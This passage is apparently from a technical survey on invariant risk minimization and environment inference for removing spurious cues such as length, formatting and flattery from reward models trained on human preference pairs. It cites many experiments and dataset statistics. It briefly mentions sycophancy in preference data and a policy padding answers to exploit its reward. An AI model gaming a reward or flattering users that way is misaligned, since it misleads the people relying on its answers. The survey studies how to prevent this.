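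Developers usually need group labels to decide when to stop training, although the method was supposed to replace those labels. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) compares published results for EIIL with and without a validation set that has human group labels. Accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group was 78.7% with the labeled set and 64.5% without it, slightly below the paper's own figure of 66.4% for pooled training. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.8% to 41.7%, compared with 54.3% for pooled training. The equivalent for preference data would be a validation set with enough pairs in which a shorter or less flattering answer is clearly better.

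### Two explanations for the same pairs

A better stopping rule wouldn't solve the problem in general. Lin and colleagues prove that pooled data is not enough to identify the invariant features, because processes with different invariant features can produce the same data.

Their example has two binary features, which map directly to quality and length. Suppose 10,000 pairs come from two equally large source datasets, but nobody recorded which dataset each pair came from.

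| Winning response | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Better and longer | 6,375 |
| Better and shorter | 1,125 |
| Worse and longer | 2,125 |
| Worse and shorter | 375 |

One explanation is that length is the unstable cue. The longer response wins 80% of the time in one dataset and 90% in the other, while the better response wins 75% of the time in both. Another is that quality is the unstable cue, perhaps because one group of annotators checked facts more carefully. The better response then wins 80% of the time in one dataset and 70% in the other, while the longer response wins 85% of the time in both. Both explanations produce exactly the counts in the table.

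If the source of each pair were recorded, invariant risk minimization would drop length in the first case and quality in the second. Without the sources, an algorithm gets the same input in both cases, so it must return the same answer. EIIL removes length in both, because length is the stronger cue in the pooled pairs and so determines how the reference model ranks them.

A developer who knows that length is unwanted might be happy with that answer under either explanation. But that knowledge doesn't come from the preference pairs, and developers lack it for the attributes nobody has thought of, which are the ones environment inference is supposed to catch.

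Lin and colleagues tested the example with images. Colored MNIST matches the first explanation, with shape corresponding to quality and color to length. They also built a variant, MCOLOR, in which color is the true signal and matches the label 85% of the time in every environment. Shape matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

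| Method | Environments provided | Colored MNIST, test accuracy | MCOLOR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the true signal alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Pooled training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |

EIIL does slightly better than invariant risk minimization on the first dataset but very poorly on the second, where it relies on shape and ignores color. Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong, does poorly on the first and well on the second. Only invariant risk minimization, which is given the true environments, does well on both.

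Lin and colleagues' theorem covers any pooled distribution in which the spurious features are related to the label. They show how to construct another process that gives the same distribution but has a different set of invariant features. An inference method therefore needs an additional assumption or additional data to succeed. EIIL assumes that the reference model relies mainly on spurious features.

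### Learning the split from metadata

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses additional data. It takes auxiliary variables $Z$ that accompany each example, such as a date or a location, and learns a function $\rho$ that maps them to the example's shares in $K$ environments. Two examples with the same $Z$ always get the same shares, whatever their labels.

The model consists of features $\Phi$ and a predictor $\omega$ that uses them. To measure whether the features are invariant, ZIN also trains a separate predictor $\omega_k$ for each environment. The objective is

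$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho_k}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho_k}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the pooled loss and $R_{\rho_k}$ weights each example by its share in environment $k$. If a separate predictor does better in some environment than the common one, the features have an unstable link to the label and the penalty is positive. The function $\rho$ looks for the split that makes this penalty largest, while the features change to make it small. Unlike in EIIL, the split can change as the model learns.

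For ZIN, the stability and variation conditions are defined over all the splits that the metadata allow. Stability has to hold for every $\rho$, because the search will use any split that makes quality look unstable. Variation requires only that each spurious attribute's link to the label changes under at least one $\rho$, which can differ between attributes. Lin and colleagues prove that this version of the two conditions is necessary and sufficient.

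The same analysis shows why inferring environments from the pairs themselves is risky. Stability fails if $\rho$ can depend on the label, on the input and label together, or on an index that identifies each example. EIIL is a case of the last kind because it gives every example its own share. A developer could accidentally recreate this problem by combining a very flexible $\rho$ with a timestamp that is different for every pair. Recording dates only by month, or using a small network for $\rho$, would limit the risk. Lin and colleagues used a network with two layers and 32 hidden units.

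In the synthetic test with a spurious feature that changed over time, ZIN received only the time of each example, not its environment. When the wanted feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 85.5% for invariant risk minimization with the true environments. On house prices, ZIN used construction years as metadata, and its largest error was 0.48, against 0.67 for pooled training and 1.39 for EIIL. Invariant risk minimization with equal ten-year segments had an error of 0.68, so ZIN's learned division did better than this arbitrary one. Giving EIIL the construction year as an extra input did not help.

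Lin and colleagues recommend using as much metadata as the stability condition allows. Most preference datasets could supply some of the fields below, but each field carries a risk.

| Metadata | What might vary with it | How it could violate stability |
|---|---|---|
| Time of labeling | Preference for length or formatting, as people get used to longer answers | New instructions change what annotators reward |
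| Annotator or annotator group | Liking for compliments, patience with long answers | Taste and care affect the choice directly |
| Source dataset | Typical response lengths, the models that wrote the responses | Instructions differ between projects |
| Topic of the prompt | How much detail a typical question needs | Annotators judge quality less reliably on difficult topics |

Annotator identity is the hardest case, because annotators differ both in how much they like compliments and in how carefully they judge quality. Topic and time are safer because they affect the choice less directly, but the unwanted cues may also vary less across them.

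### Other assumptions about spurious attributes

Without metadata, a method needs another way to tell wanted features from spurious ones. In *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) assume that the pooled data contain hidden groups that differ in how spurious features relate to the label. Their algorithm fits several predictors and assigns each example to the one that explains its label best. It then trains an invariant model on the resulting groups and uses the features this model leaves out to form better groups in the next round.

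Liu and colleagues also show why recorded environments may need further division. Suppose cats appear over water in 90% of their photographs in two environments, but a photographer's signature is mostly on the cats in one environment and mostly on the dogs in the other. Comparing the environments exposes the signature as a spurious cue but not the background, because the background pattern is the same in both. Separating the majority of photographs in each environment, which follow that pattern, from the minority that don't would expose the background too. A source dataset that pools several groups of annotators could hide variation in length in the same way.

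In one of their simulations, the method's largest error across ten test environments was 0.465, compared with 0.613 for EIIL and 0.472 for invariant risk minimization given the true environments. In Lin and colleagues' synthetic classification test, however, its accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. The method also requires every input variable to be either wanted or spurious. That assumption suits a table of house features but not the raw text of a response. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the clustering to learned features.

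According to Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, that extension requires a lot of computation with large datasets and large pretrained models. They instead train a single network with several output heads, one for each environment. Each example is assigned to the head that predicts its label best, and training encourages the heads to differ. One extra loss term keeps the current invariant model's average loss similar across environments, so that the split doesn't separate examples by the wanted features. Another makes the environment independent of the label, which rules out the trivial solution of one environment per class.

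That last safeguard would do little for preference pairs. When the responses are in arbitrary order, both environments have about the same proportion of each label, even if one contains the correctly ranked pairs and the other the misranked pairs. The term that uses the invariant model would have to protect quality instead, and it helps only once that model has learned something about quality.

Other researchers repeat the inference because two environments may expose only one of several spurious attributes, although Zhou and colleagues note that few environments can be enough when spurious variation has a simple structure. Creager describes work by Mishra and Liu that runs EIIL several times and improves the final model, but Creager's own early attempts at repetition were unstable. A second round would help a reward model if the first had removed its reliance on length but not on flattery,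 but would harm it if quality were the strongest remaining cue.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) studies graphs such as molecules and proposes two minimal assumptions. The link between each spurious part and the label must vary across the training environments, and the invariant and spurious parts must never be equally strong predictors. Chen, Bian and colleagues interpret the second assumption to mean that the same kind of part is always the stronger predictor, and they write that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. But both explanations in that example meet this condition, because length is always the stronger cue and is spurious in one explanation and invariant in the other. Their method also splits examples by whether an assistant model predicts them correctly, and it still needs that model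 to pick up the spurious part.

XRM, the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, relies on how quickly a network learns a feature. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the data, and has each predict the labels of the other half. When a network confidently contradicts the label of an example it wasn't trained on, the algorithm often replaces that label with the prediction for further training. With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time. This makes the networks rely increasingly on whatever they learned first. After training, an example goes into the error environment if either network gets its original label wrong.

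XRM avoids two weaknesses of EIIL. Memorized examples are less likely to end up among the correct predictions, because one of the networks never trained on them, and researchers can use the number of replaced labels to choose training settings without any group labels. Across Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, XRM's environments gave an average worst-group accuracy of 80.4%, practically the same as with human group labels.

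Pezeshki and colleagues then tested XRM on four versions of Colored MNIST. When shape was the true signal, XRM reached 71% and 82% accuracy, compared with 37% and 67% for pooled training. Shape was also the stronger cue in the version where XRM reached 82%, so XRM can succeed where splitting the data by a fully trained model's errors would probably remove the wrong feature. When color was the true signal, XRM reached only 40% and 57%, compared with 75% and 85% for pooled training, because color is easier to learn than shape.

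This assumption is more plausible for preference data than the one behind EIIL. A network can probably detect length, lists or an opening compliment long before it can check a fact. But some wanted features may also be easy to learn, such as whether an answer is in the right language, and XRM would tend to treat them as spurious. Wrong labels remain a problem. Pezeshki and colleagues mention that research on noisy labels uses similar confident mistakes on unseen examples to find labels that a model has memorized. A mislabeled pair would therefore often land in the same environment as a correctly labeled pair in which the shorter answer was preferred.

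## Controlled experiments with known biases in text

Constructed splits let researchers test the invariance penalty on a spurious cue they chose. They usually reverse the cue in the test set, so a model that relies on it loses accuracy. The studies in this section used text classification, where a model labels a text instead of choosing between two responses.

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, used positive and negative sentences from film reviews. In training, they ended most positive sentences with a period and most negative ones with an exclamation mark, so that the punctuation matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test, it matched only 10% of the time. They also flipped a quarter of the labels, which made the words a weaker predictor than the punctuation in training. Training on the pooled data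 gave 30.4% test accuracy. Invariant risk minimization gave 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained without the planted punctuation (61.5%). But the model was a very simple average of word vectors and had to ignore only one character.

### Planted cues in a larger model

*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) moves step by step from a toy problem to real biases. It uses natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

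In the toy version, the premise and the hypothesis are single letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis if they match. The researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels and added a second letter to the hypothesis. This added letter matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test, it always indicated the wrong label. The model trained on pooled data scored 0%, and the model trained with invariant risk minimization scored 100%.

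The next experiment used SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs, with one of three artificial tokens added before each hypothesis. The token matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The model was BERT, a pretrained language model, with all of its weights trainable.

| Test examples in which the token matches the label | Pooled training | Invariant risk minimization | Trained without tokens |
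|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33% | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

When the token was always wrong, invariant risk minimization recovered a little under half of the accuracy that pooled training had lost. Pooled training also lost less accuracy than in the toy problem, because BERT could predict the label about 90% of the time from the sentences alone and didn't need to rely mainly on a token that was right 80% of the time. Interpolating between the first two rows suggests that invariant risk minimization does better than pooled training only if the token matches the label less than about 63% of the time.

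### A recipe for natural biases

Researchers can't insert or remove a natural bias the way they can a token. In SNLI, for example, a hypothesis with a negation word is more likely to contradict its premise, and a model can often guess the label without reading the premise. To build environments from such a bias, Dranker and colleagues first trained a model that sees only the biased feature, in this case a copy of BERT that reads only the hypothesis. They then scored each training example with a copy that had not trained on it.

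The biased model's predictions divide the examples into three groups. An example is unbiased if the predicted probabilities are close to uniform. Otherwise it is aligned if the model guesses the label correctly and misaligned if it guesses wrong. The researchers discarded examples for which the two most likely labels had similar probabilities. They then sampled $m$ aligned, $n$ misaligned and $k$ unbiased examples for each environment, which gives

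$$\text{strength} = \frac{m}{m+n}, \qquad \text{prevalence} = \frac{m+n}{m+n+k}$$

Strength is how often the cue is right when it is present, and prevalence is how many examples contain it.

With bias strengths of 70% and 90%, invariant risk minimization raised accuracy on misaligned examples from 62.6% to 65.1%. It lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 91.4% on aligned examples and from 84.5% to 82.6% on unbiased ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with another bias, in which sentence pairs that share many words tend to have the label "entailment." The score on misaligned examples rose from 62.7 to 64.1, but it varied by 3.9 points between runs, so this gain could be due to chance.

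Part of the reason may be that misaligned examples are harder. Human annotators disagreed about them much more often than about the others, so even a model without the bias would probably do worse on them. The environment with more misaligned examples therefore also has noisier labels, which violates the stability condition.

### The same recipe for length

When the bias is length, a word count replaces the biased model. Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs with a clear difference in length, and the longer response won in 7,000 of them. The developer can randomly sample from the 7,000 aligned and 3,000 misaligned pairs to create two environments of 5,000 pairs each.

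| | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% |
| Second environment | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |

This uses every pair once. Two equally large environments can do so only if their agreement rates average 70%, the overall rate. With rates of 70% and 90%, the developer would have to leave out 1,250 pairs, all won by the shorter response, and those pairs are the clearest evidence that length isn't what people want.

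Pairs whose responses are similar in length correspond to the unbiased examples. Adding 1,000 of them to each environment would lower the prevalence of the length cue from 100% to 83%. For flattery, the developer would need a flattery score for every response. For a mixture of style features, they would need a small reward model that takes only those features as input.

The recipe sorts pairs by which response won, so it has the risk described earlier for splits based on the label. In the earlier example where quality and length were related among the winners, the better response won 86% of the time when the longer one won and 50% of the time when the shorter one did. With the environments in the table, the better response would win 71% of the time in the first and 79% in the second. This gap is smaller than under a full split by outcome, but the gap for length shrinks in the same proportion.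 By the earlier calculation for a single cue, dropping length lowers the penalized loss once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 11, and dropping quality lowers it once $\lambda$ exceeds about 85.

### Prevalence, strength and data size

Dranker and colleagues also varied the prevalence of the bias, its strength and the amount of data, one at a time. Higher prevalence helped invariant risk minimization. With planted tokens, the method outperformed pooled training only when most examples contained an informative token. Their explanation is that the penalty can better detect an unstable cue when more examples contain it. For the length split, this is a reason not to add too many pairs of similar length.

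They varied the strength of the bias by raising both match rates together, keeping them 20 percentage points apart. As the cue became more reliable in training, pooled training did worse on misaligned examples. Invariant risk minimization stayed roughly level with planted tokens. It removed only part of the natural biases, so its performance there also fell, though more slowly than that of pooled training.

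Smaller training sets favored pooled training. With the word-overlap bias, invariant risk minimization outperformed pooled training only at the largest size tested, roughly 150,000 examples. Even the smallest training sets had 25,000 examples, more than twice the number of pairs in the length example.

In some runs on the smaller natural-bias datasets, the model collapsed to a solution that ignores its input, with accuracy near chance even on the training data. This resembles the collapse that Kamath and colleagues found at large $\lambda$. A collapsed reward model would give every response about the same score. A developer could detect this without a special test set, because accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs would be near 50%, but the training run would be wasted.

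The gains also didn't carry over to benchmarks built by other researchers. Invariant risk minimization did worse than pooled training on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that mislead models relying on word overlap. The two methods did about equally well on a second benchmark, in which people had rewritten the premises. Dranker and colleagues suspect that these benchmarks contain different biases from the ones their environments varied. Similarly, splitting preference data into environments that differ in word count might do little to stop a policy from padding its answers with headings.

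### Three ways a shortcut can arise

Grunenwald and colleagues got much larger gains in 2026. They created shortcuts in three ways, using Amazon book reviews that readers rated helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four subjects (AG News), and film descriptions labeled thrillers or romances (IMDB).

In the first kind of shortcut, the label produces the cue. The researchers flipped 20% of the labels, then inserted the artificial token, a word such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of" throughout the text. The token matched the label at rates of 70% and 90%.

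The second kind is confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both the label and the cue. In preference data, the hidden factor could be the model that wrote a response, if a stronger model writes better answers and also uses more lists. To test this, the researchers generated the hidden factor at random and let it change some of the labels. The inserted word differed from the factor 1% of the time in one environment and 10% of the time in the other.

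The third is selection bias, which comes from the choice of examples, not from inserted text. The researchers sampled the data so that 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other followed a chosen pattern. In the pattern for film descriptions, romances were long and thrillers short. For news articles, each subject had its own typical length, and for book reviews, the helpful ones had high star ratings. Preference data could acquire a length bias this way if a developer keeps only pairs that several annotators agree on, and annotators agree more often when the better answer is also longer.

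The test sets reversed each cue completely. The table gives accuracy with pooled training, followed by accuracy with invariant risk minimization.

| Source of the shortcut | Amazon book reviews | AG News | IMDB genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces the cue | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

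The gains range from 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data with the same shortcut as in training, invariant risk minimization lost 2.2 to 11.7 points. The two length experiments are the most relevant to reward models. When long descriptions stopped indicating romance, invariant risk minimization reached 70.1% accuracy instead of 20.9%, but it was 7.8 points less accurate on data where the pattern still held.

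The confounding results are less certain than the others. In a separate comparison of penalty weights, pooled training outperformed invariant risk minimization in all 12 combinations of corpus and label noise with a confounded shortcut, but the accompanying text reports that invariant risk minimization did better throughout.

Label noise also affects the size of the gains. When 20% noise was added to the labels of the film descriptions with inserted words, pooled training fell from 51.6% to 14.9%, while invariant risk minimization at the default $\lambda$ of 100 rose from 68.5% to 73.3%. On the news articles without added noise, pooled training did better (80.7% against 73.3%). Invariant risk minimization is therefore most useful when the wanted features predict the label poorly. This may suit preference data, where annotators often make mistakes. But these researchers added noise evenly,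 while human mistakes are concentrated in pairs of similar quality.

### How wide the gap has to be

Using the colored digits, Choe and colleagues varied the gap between two environments in how often color matched the label, while keeping the average at 80%. Invariant risk minimization beat pooled training with any gap, and did better than chance once the gap reached 5 percentage points. As the gap widened, its accuracy approached 70.6%, the accuracy of a model trained on uncolored digits.

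Grunenwald and colleagues repeated this with text and found the same pattern for all three kinds of shortcut. Accuracy tended to rise as the gap grew, but even small gaps helped, which they consider encouraging for real data, where differences between domains may be subtle. However, each of their environments contained at least 35,000 examples, and the intended link was the same in both by design. Two source datasets used as environments may not meet either condition.

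Choe and colleagues also varied the link the model should learn. They kept the original match rates for color, 80% and 90%, but gave the environments different rates of wrong labels. When those rates differed by 5 points, accuracy in the reversed test was still 70.4%. At 10 points, equal to the gap between the color match rates, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. At larger differences, the model increasingly followed color.

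The penalty removes whichever feature's link to the preference labels varies more between environments. If one group of annotators makes mistakes on 10% of pairs and another on 25%, the rate at which quality agrees with the labels could differ between the groups by as much as the rate for length. A developer who sees a large difference for length should also check whether the groups are equally accurate, for example by having both label the same few hundred pairs.

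### Gender in biographies and actors in reviews

Grunenwald and colleagues ran two further tests with cues that have meaning. Bias in Bios is a collection of short biographies, each labeled with a profession and a gender. The task was to tell two professions apart, one held mostly by men and the other mostly by women. The biographies contain names and pronouns, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. They sampled the data so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, and flipped 25% of the training labels. Every test biography described someone of the minority gender in their profession.

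Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with pooled training to 78.8% with invariant risk minimization. It rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five pairs with the most similar biographies, such as physician and nurse, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar pairs, such as rapper and nurse. Models trained on pooled data relied more on gender when the professions were hard to tell apart. A reward model may likewise rely more on length when two responses are close in quality, which is common when both come from the same language model.

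The second test, ActorCorr, adds actors' names to film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name appears mainly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. Only 5% of the training reviews contain an added name, and the name matches the label 100% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other.

| Test reviews | Pooled training | Invariant risk minimization, $\lambda$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
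| Name matches the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three combined | 73.9% | 70.4% |

The penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names but also less accurate overall. With $\lambda$ at 10, however, overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly higher than with pooled training, but most of the sensitivity remained.

The averages also don't show that the effect differed between the two classes. At $\lambda$ = 100, a misleading name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points. It raised accuracy on positive reviews by 5.1 points, so the penalty had reversed the effect of the cue there instead of removing it. Similarly, a reward model might penalize long answers to some kinds of prompt and still favor them for others, and an average over all prompts could make it look neutral.

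### Why the gains differ so much

The gap between the two studies is large even where their designs are similar.

| | Dranker and colleagues, planted token | Grunenwald and colleagues, inserted words |
|---|---|---|
| Match rates in training | 70% and 90% | 70% and 90% |
| What training can change | All of BERT | One linear layer on a frozen DistilBERT |
| Added label noise | None | 20% |
| Position of the cue | Once, at the start | Throughout the text |
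| Data used to choose $\lambda$ | None with a reversed cue | Accuracy with the cue reversed |
| Gain when the cue is reversed | 4.3 points | 38.1 to 58.1 points |

Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, so that pooled training and invariant risk minimization would use the same features. Freezing it may also have made the penalty more effective, because a network that can fit every training example can satisfy the penalty while still relying on the cue. For example, when a reward model ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 10, the gradient with respect to the dummy scale is only about 0.0005. If the model memorizes the training pairs where length predicts the wrong preference and gives every pair a margin that large, the penalty nearly vanishes, even if the model still uses length on new pairs.

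*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for linear classifiers with more features than training examples. In the cases it constructs, an invariant classifier exists, but any method that always fits the training data with some margin ends up relying on the spurious feature. In the paper's simulations, invariant risk minimization clearly beat pooled training with few features and practically coincided with it with many. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) similarly concludes that invariant risk minimization turns into pooled training when the model overfits.

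Grunenwald and colleagues trained a linear layer with 768 features on tens of thousands of noisy labels, too many for it to memorize. BERT had far more capacity, but it was trained for only about five epochs, so it's unclear whether it fit all of its training examples. Freezing a network doesn't guarantee that the layer trained on top of it is too small to memorize the data. In another experiment by Wald and colleagues, on bird photographs, a fairness penalty stopped working once a linear classifier on a frozen network had about 1,000 random features. Large language models produce several thousand features, so a linear reward model trained on 10,000 pairs could have the same problem.

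Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested the effect of freezing, though on images. They trained a network to represent a wide range of features, then applied invariant risk minimization with the network either frozen or trainable. Accuracy on the colored digits was 69.9% with the frozen network and 66.5% with the trainable one. When they started a trainable network at the correct solution, which used only shape, it shifted back toward using color even under the largest penalty they tried.

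On tumor images from several hospitals, freezing the features raised the accuracy of invariant risk minimization from 71.6% to 78.0%. But it also raised the accuracy of pooled training from 72.8% to 78.2%, so the penalty contributed nothing there. Freezing a network that had only ordinary training gave no clear improvement. For freezing to help, then, the frozen features have to include the wanted ones in usable form. In a reward model, a linear layer must be able to predict from the language model's features whether an answer is correct, which is harder than predicting its genre.

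An earlier study, *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020), used a frozen encoder and still found only modest gains. The task was to classify online comments as toxic or not, with mentions of a demographic group as the spurious cue. The cue matched the label in 80% and 90% of comments in the two training environments and in 10% of test comments. Invariant risk minimization improved accuracy by about 5 to 10 points for three of the four groups and not at all for the fourth. The researchers added no label noise, and they note that a model can't easily tell from the text whether a comment is about a group. A frozen encoder thus probably explains only part of the difference, and the label noise and a cue repeated throughout the text probably contribute too.

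### What changes with preference pairs

Adragna and colleagues also looked for the feature their model used instead of the demographic cue. They represented each comment once by the sum of its word vectors, which reflects comment length, and once by the average, which does not. Invariant risk minimization reached 62.3% with the sum and 50.0%, or chance, with the average. The model had apparently learned to predict toxicity from comment length, which counted as invariant because only the demographic cue had been varied across environments. A split designed to remove flattery from a reward model could likewise leave the model's reliance on length unchanged or even increase it.

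Most of the planted cues are related to the correct label only because the researchers made them so. A planted token has no bearing on whether one sentence entails another, and a long description doesn't make a film a romance. In preference data, longer responses tend to be more complete, so a penalty that removes the effect of length may also remove some of the reward for completeness. The actors' names are the closest case in these experiments, because their associations may carry some real information about a review. In that experiment, the penalty lowered overall accuracy when its weight was high.

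A complete reversal is also an extreme test, because people are unlikely to start preferring the shorter answer in every pair. If longer answers are still preferred about as often as usual, a reward model trained with the penalty will probably predict new human preferences slightly less accurately. Any benefit should appear when a policy optimizes the reward and starts writing answers that are long without being better, but none of these studies trained a policy.

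These experiments also leave open how well recorded splits would work. Dranker and colleagues constructed all of their environments from the cue itself, although Grunenwald and colleagues describe the experiments as a test of text genres as environments, which would be the closest parallel to prompt domains. Adragna and colleagues suggest that different online forums could provide natural variation in a cue, but they did not test this. For preference data, the equivalent test would start by measuring how much the agreement rate for length or flattery differs across source datasets.

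## Differences between whole preference datasets

Developers often train a reward model on several pooled datasets, so the name of the source dataset is usually the easiest environment label to get. Whether splitting by source is useful depends on which attributes correlate differently with the preferred response across sources. Several studies have measured these correlations in public preference datasets, and a developer can do the same before training.

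### Checking a split before training

The developer lists the attributes of interest and records how much the two responses in each pair differ in each one. For length, this could be the difference in words. For flattery, it could be +1 if the first response is more flattering, −1 if the second is, and 0 if neither is. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these differences, separately in each environment $e$:

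$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_e + \sum_j \beta_{j,e}\,d_j\Big)$$

Here $d_j$ is the difference in attribute $j$, $\beta_{j,e}$ is the weight of that attribute in environment $e$, and $\alpha_e$ absorbs any habit of choosing the response shown first. Each weight has a standard error $s_{j,e}$. For two environments, the quantity

$$z_j = \frac{\beta_{j,1}-\beta_{j,2}}{\sqrt{s_{j,1}^2+s_{j,2}^2}}$$

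shows whether the weights differ by more than chance. Values above 2 or below −2 suggest that they do.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a regression of this kind on one dataset. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (also called Anthropic-HH) and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. Running the same regression on a second dataset would show which of these weights change.

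A regression is more informative than agreement rates alone because attributes can be correlated. Suppose that, in two source datasets, being the better response adds 1 point to the margin and being the longer one adds 0.4. The better response is also the longer one in 50% of pairs in one dataset and 80% in the other. Length then has an agreement rate of 58% in the first dataset and 71% in the second, although annotators give it the same weight in both. A reward with exactly these two weights fits both datasets, so its penalty is zero and length stays in the reward. A regression would estimate the same weight for length in both datasets, but only if it includes a measure of quality, such as ratings of correctness and completeness.

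The units must also match across datasets. Many analyses rescale each attribute by its spread within a dataset, so if length differences are typically 100 words in one dataset and 50 in another, the same effect per word looks twice as large in the first.

Estimating the weight of a rare attribute takes many pairs. With an agreement rate of 70%, 1,000 pairs that differ in an attribute give a standard error of about 0.07 for its weight. If only 5% of pairs differ in the attribute, the developer needs 20,000 pairs for the same precision. In very large datasets, even a difference too small for the penalty to use will pass the test, so the developer should consider the size of the difference as well as the test result.

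The table of weights can miss combinations of attributes that are stable even though each attribute varies. To catch these, the developer can train a reward model on the pooled data and, in each environment, regress the label on the model's reward margin alone, without the constant $\alpha_e$. The penalty is zero if the slope is 1 in every environment. In the earlier example with agreement rates of 60% and 80% for length, the slopes would be 0.48 and 1.64.

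### Three datasets on one scale

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares 40 traits in three datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 conversations, each judged by four people. The Arena data are 10,000 English conversations from mid-2024, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics.

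For every pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash decided which response showed a trait more, or that the trait did not separate them. The researchers then calculated

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}, \qquad \kappa = 2a - 1$$

where $a$ is the agreement rate and relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows the trait more. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the trait is irrelevant or that people have no preference. In MultiPref, one response was more verbose in 96% of pairs, and people preferred it in 67.5% of those, which gives a $\kappa$ of 0.35 and a strength of 0.34.

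Verbosity had a strength of 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.16 in the Arena data and 0.26 in PRISM. People favored the more verbose response in all three, but the size of the effect varies, since the 95% intervals do not overlap. Politeness had a strength of 0.14 in MultiPref, 0.01 in the Arena data and 0.15 in PRISM, so Arena users were practically indifferent to it.

Strength combines how often a trait occurs with how strongly people prefer it, so datasets with similar strength can still differ in ways that matter for a split. The table below gives the agreement rates implied by the published values of $\kappa$, with relevance in parentheses.

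| The response... | MultiPref | Arena data | PRISM dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 67.5% (96%) | 58.0% (96%) | 63.5% (94%) |
| has more structured formatting | 75.0% (47%) | 62.0% (71%) | 73.0% (20%) |
| is more polite | 70.5% (34%) | 50.5% (42%) | 63.0% (58%) |
| compliments the user's question | 73.5% (14%) | 56.5% (17%) | 57.5% (7%) |
| agrees more with the user | 52.0% (4%) | 65.5% (11%) | 56.0% (11%) |
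| agrees even if the user is wrong | 32.0% (2%) | 64.5% (5%) | 46.0% (5%) |
| refuses to answer | 59.0% (5%) | 12.5% (7%) | 33.5% (16%) |
| is more factually correct | 75.5% (14%) | 67.5% (30%) | 75.5% (26%) |

Formatting has a low strength in PRISM (0.09) only because few PRISM pairs differ in formatting. When a pair does differ, people prefer the structured response almost as often as they do in MultiPref.

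The two forms of sycophancy follow opposite patterns. MultiPref annotators liked compliments much more than Arena users did, but Arena users were more likely to choose the response that agreed with them, even when the user was wrong. Length and flattery also varied in opposite directions in the earlier example, and their combination escaped the penalty. If compliments and agreement are independent given which response won, a response with more of both would win 75% of the time in MultiPref and 71% in the Arena data. With only these two sources, a reward model could keep a preference for responses that both compliment and agree. Such a response would win only 63% of the time in PRISM, so adding PRISM as a third environment would help.

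### How large a penalty these gaps require

The next table repeats the earlier single-cue calculation with the agreement rates and relevance values, using two source datasets as equally weighted environments. For each trait, it gives the penalty weight $\lambda$ above which dropping the trait is better than keeping it.

| Trait | MultiPref and Arena | MultiPref and PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 33 | 210 |
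| Structured formatting | 51 | over 1,000 |
| Verbosity | 56 | 310 |
| Compliments | 110 | 220 |
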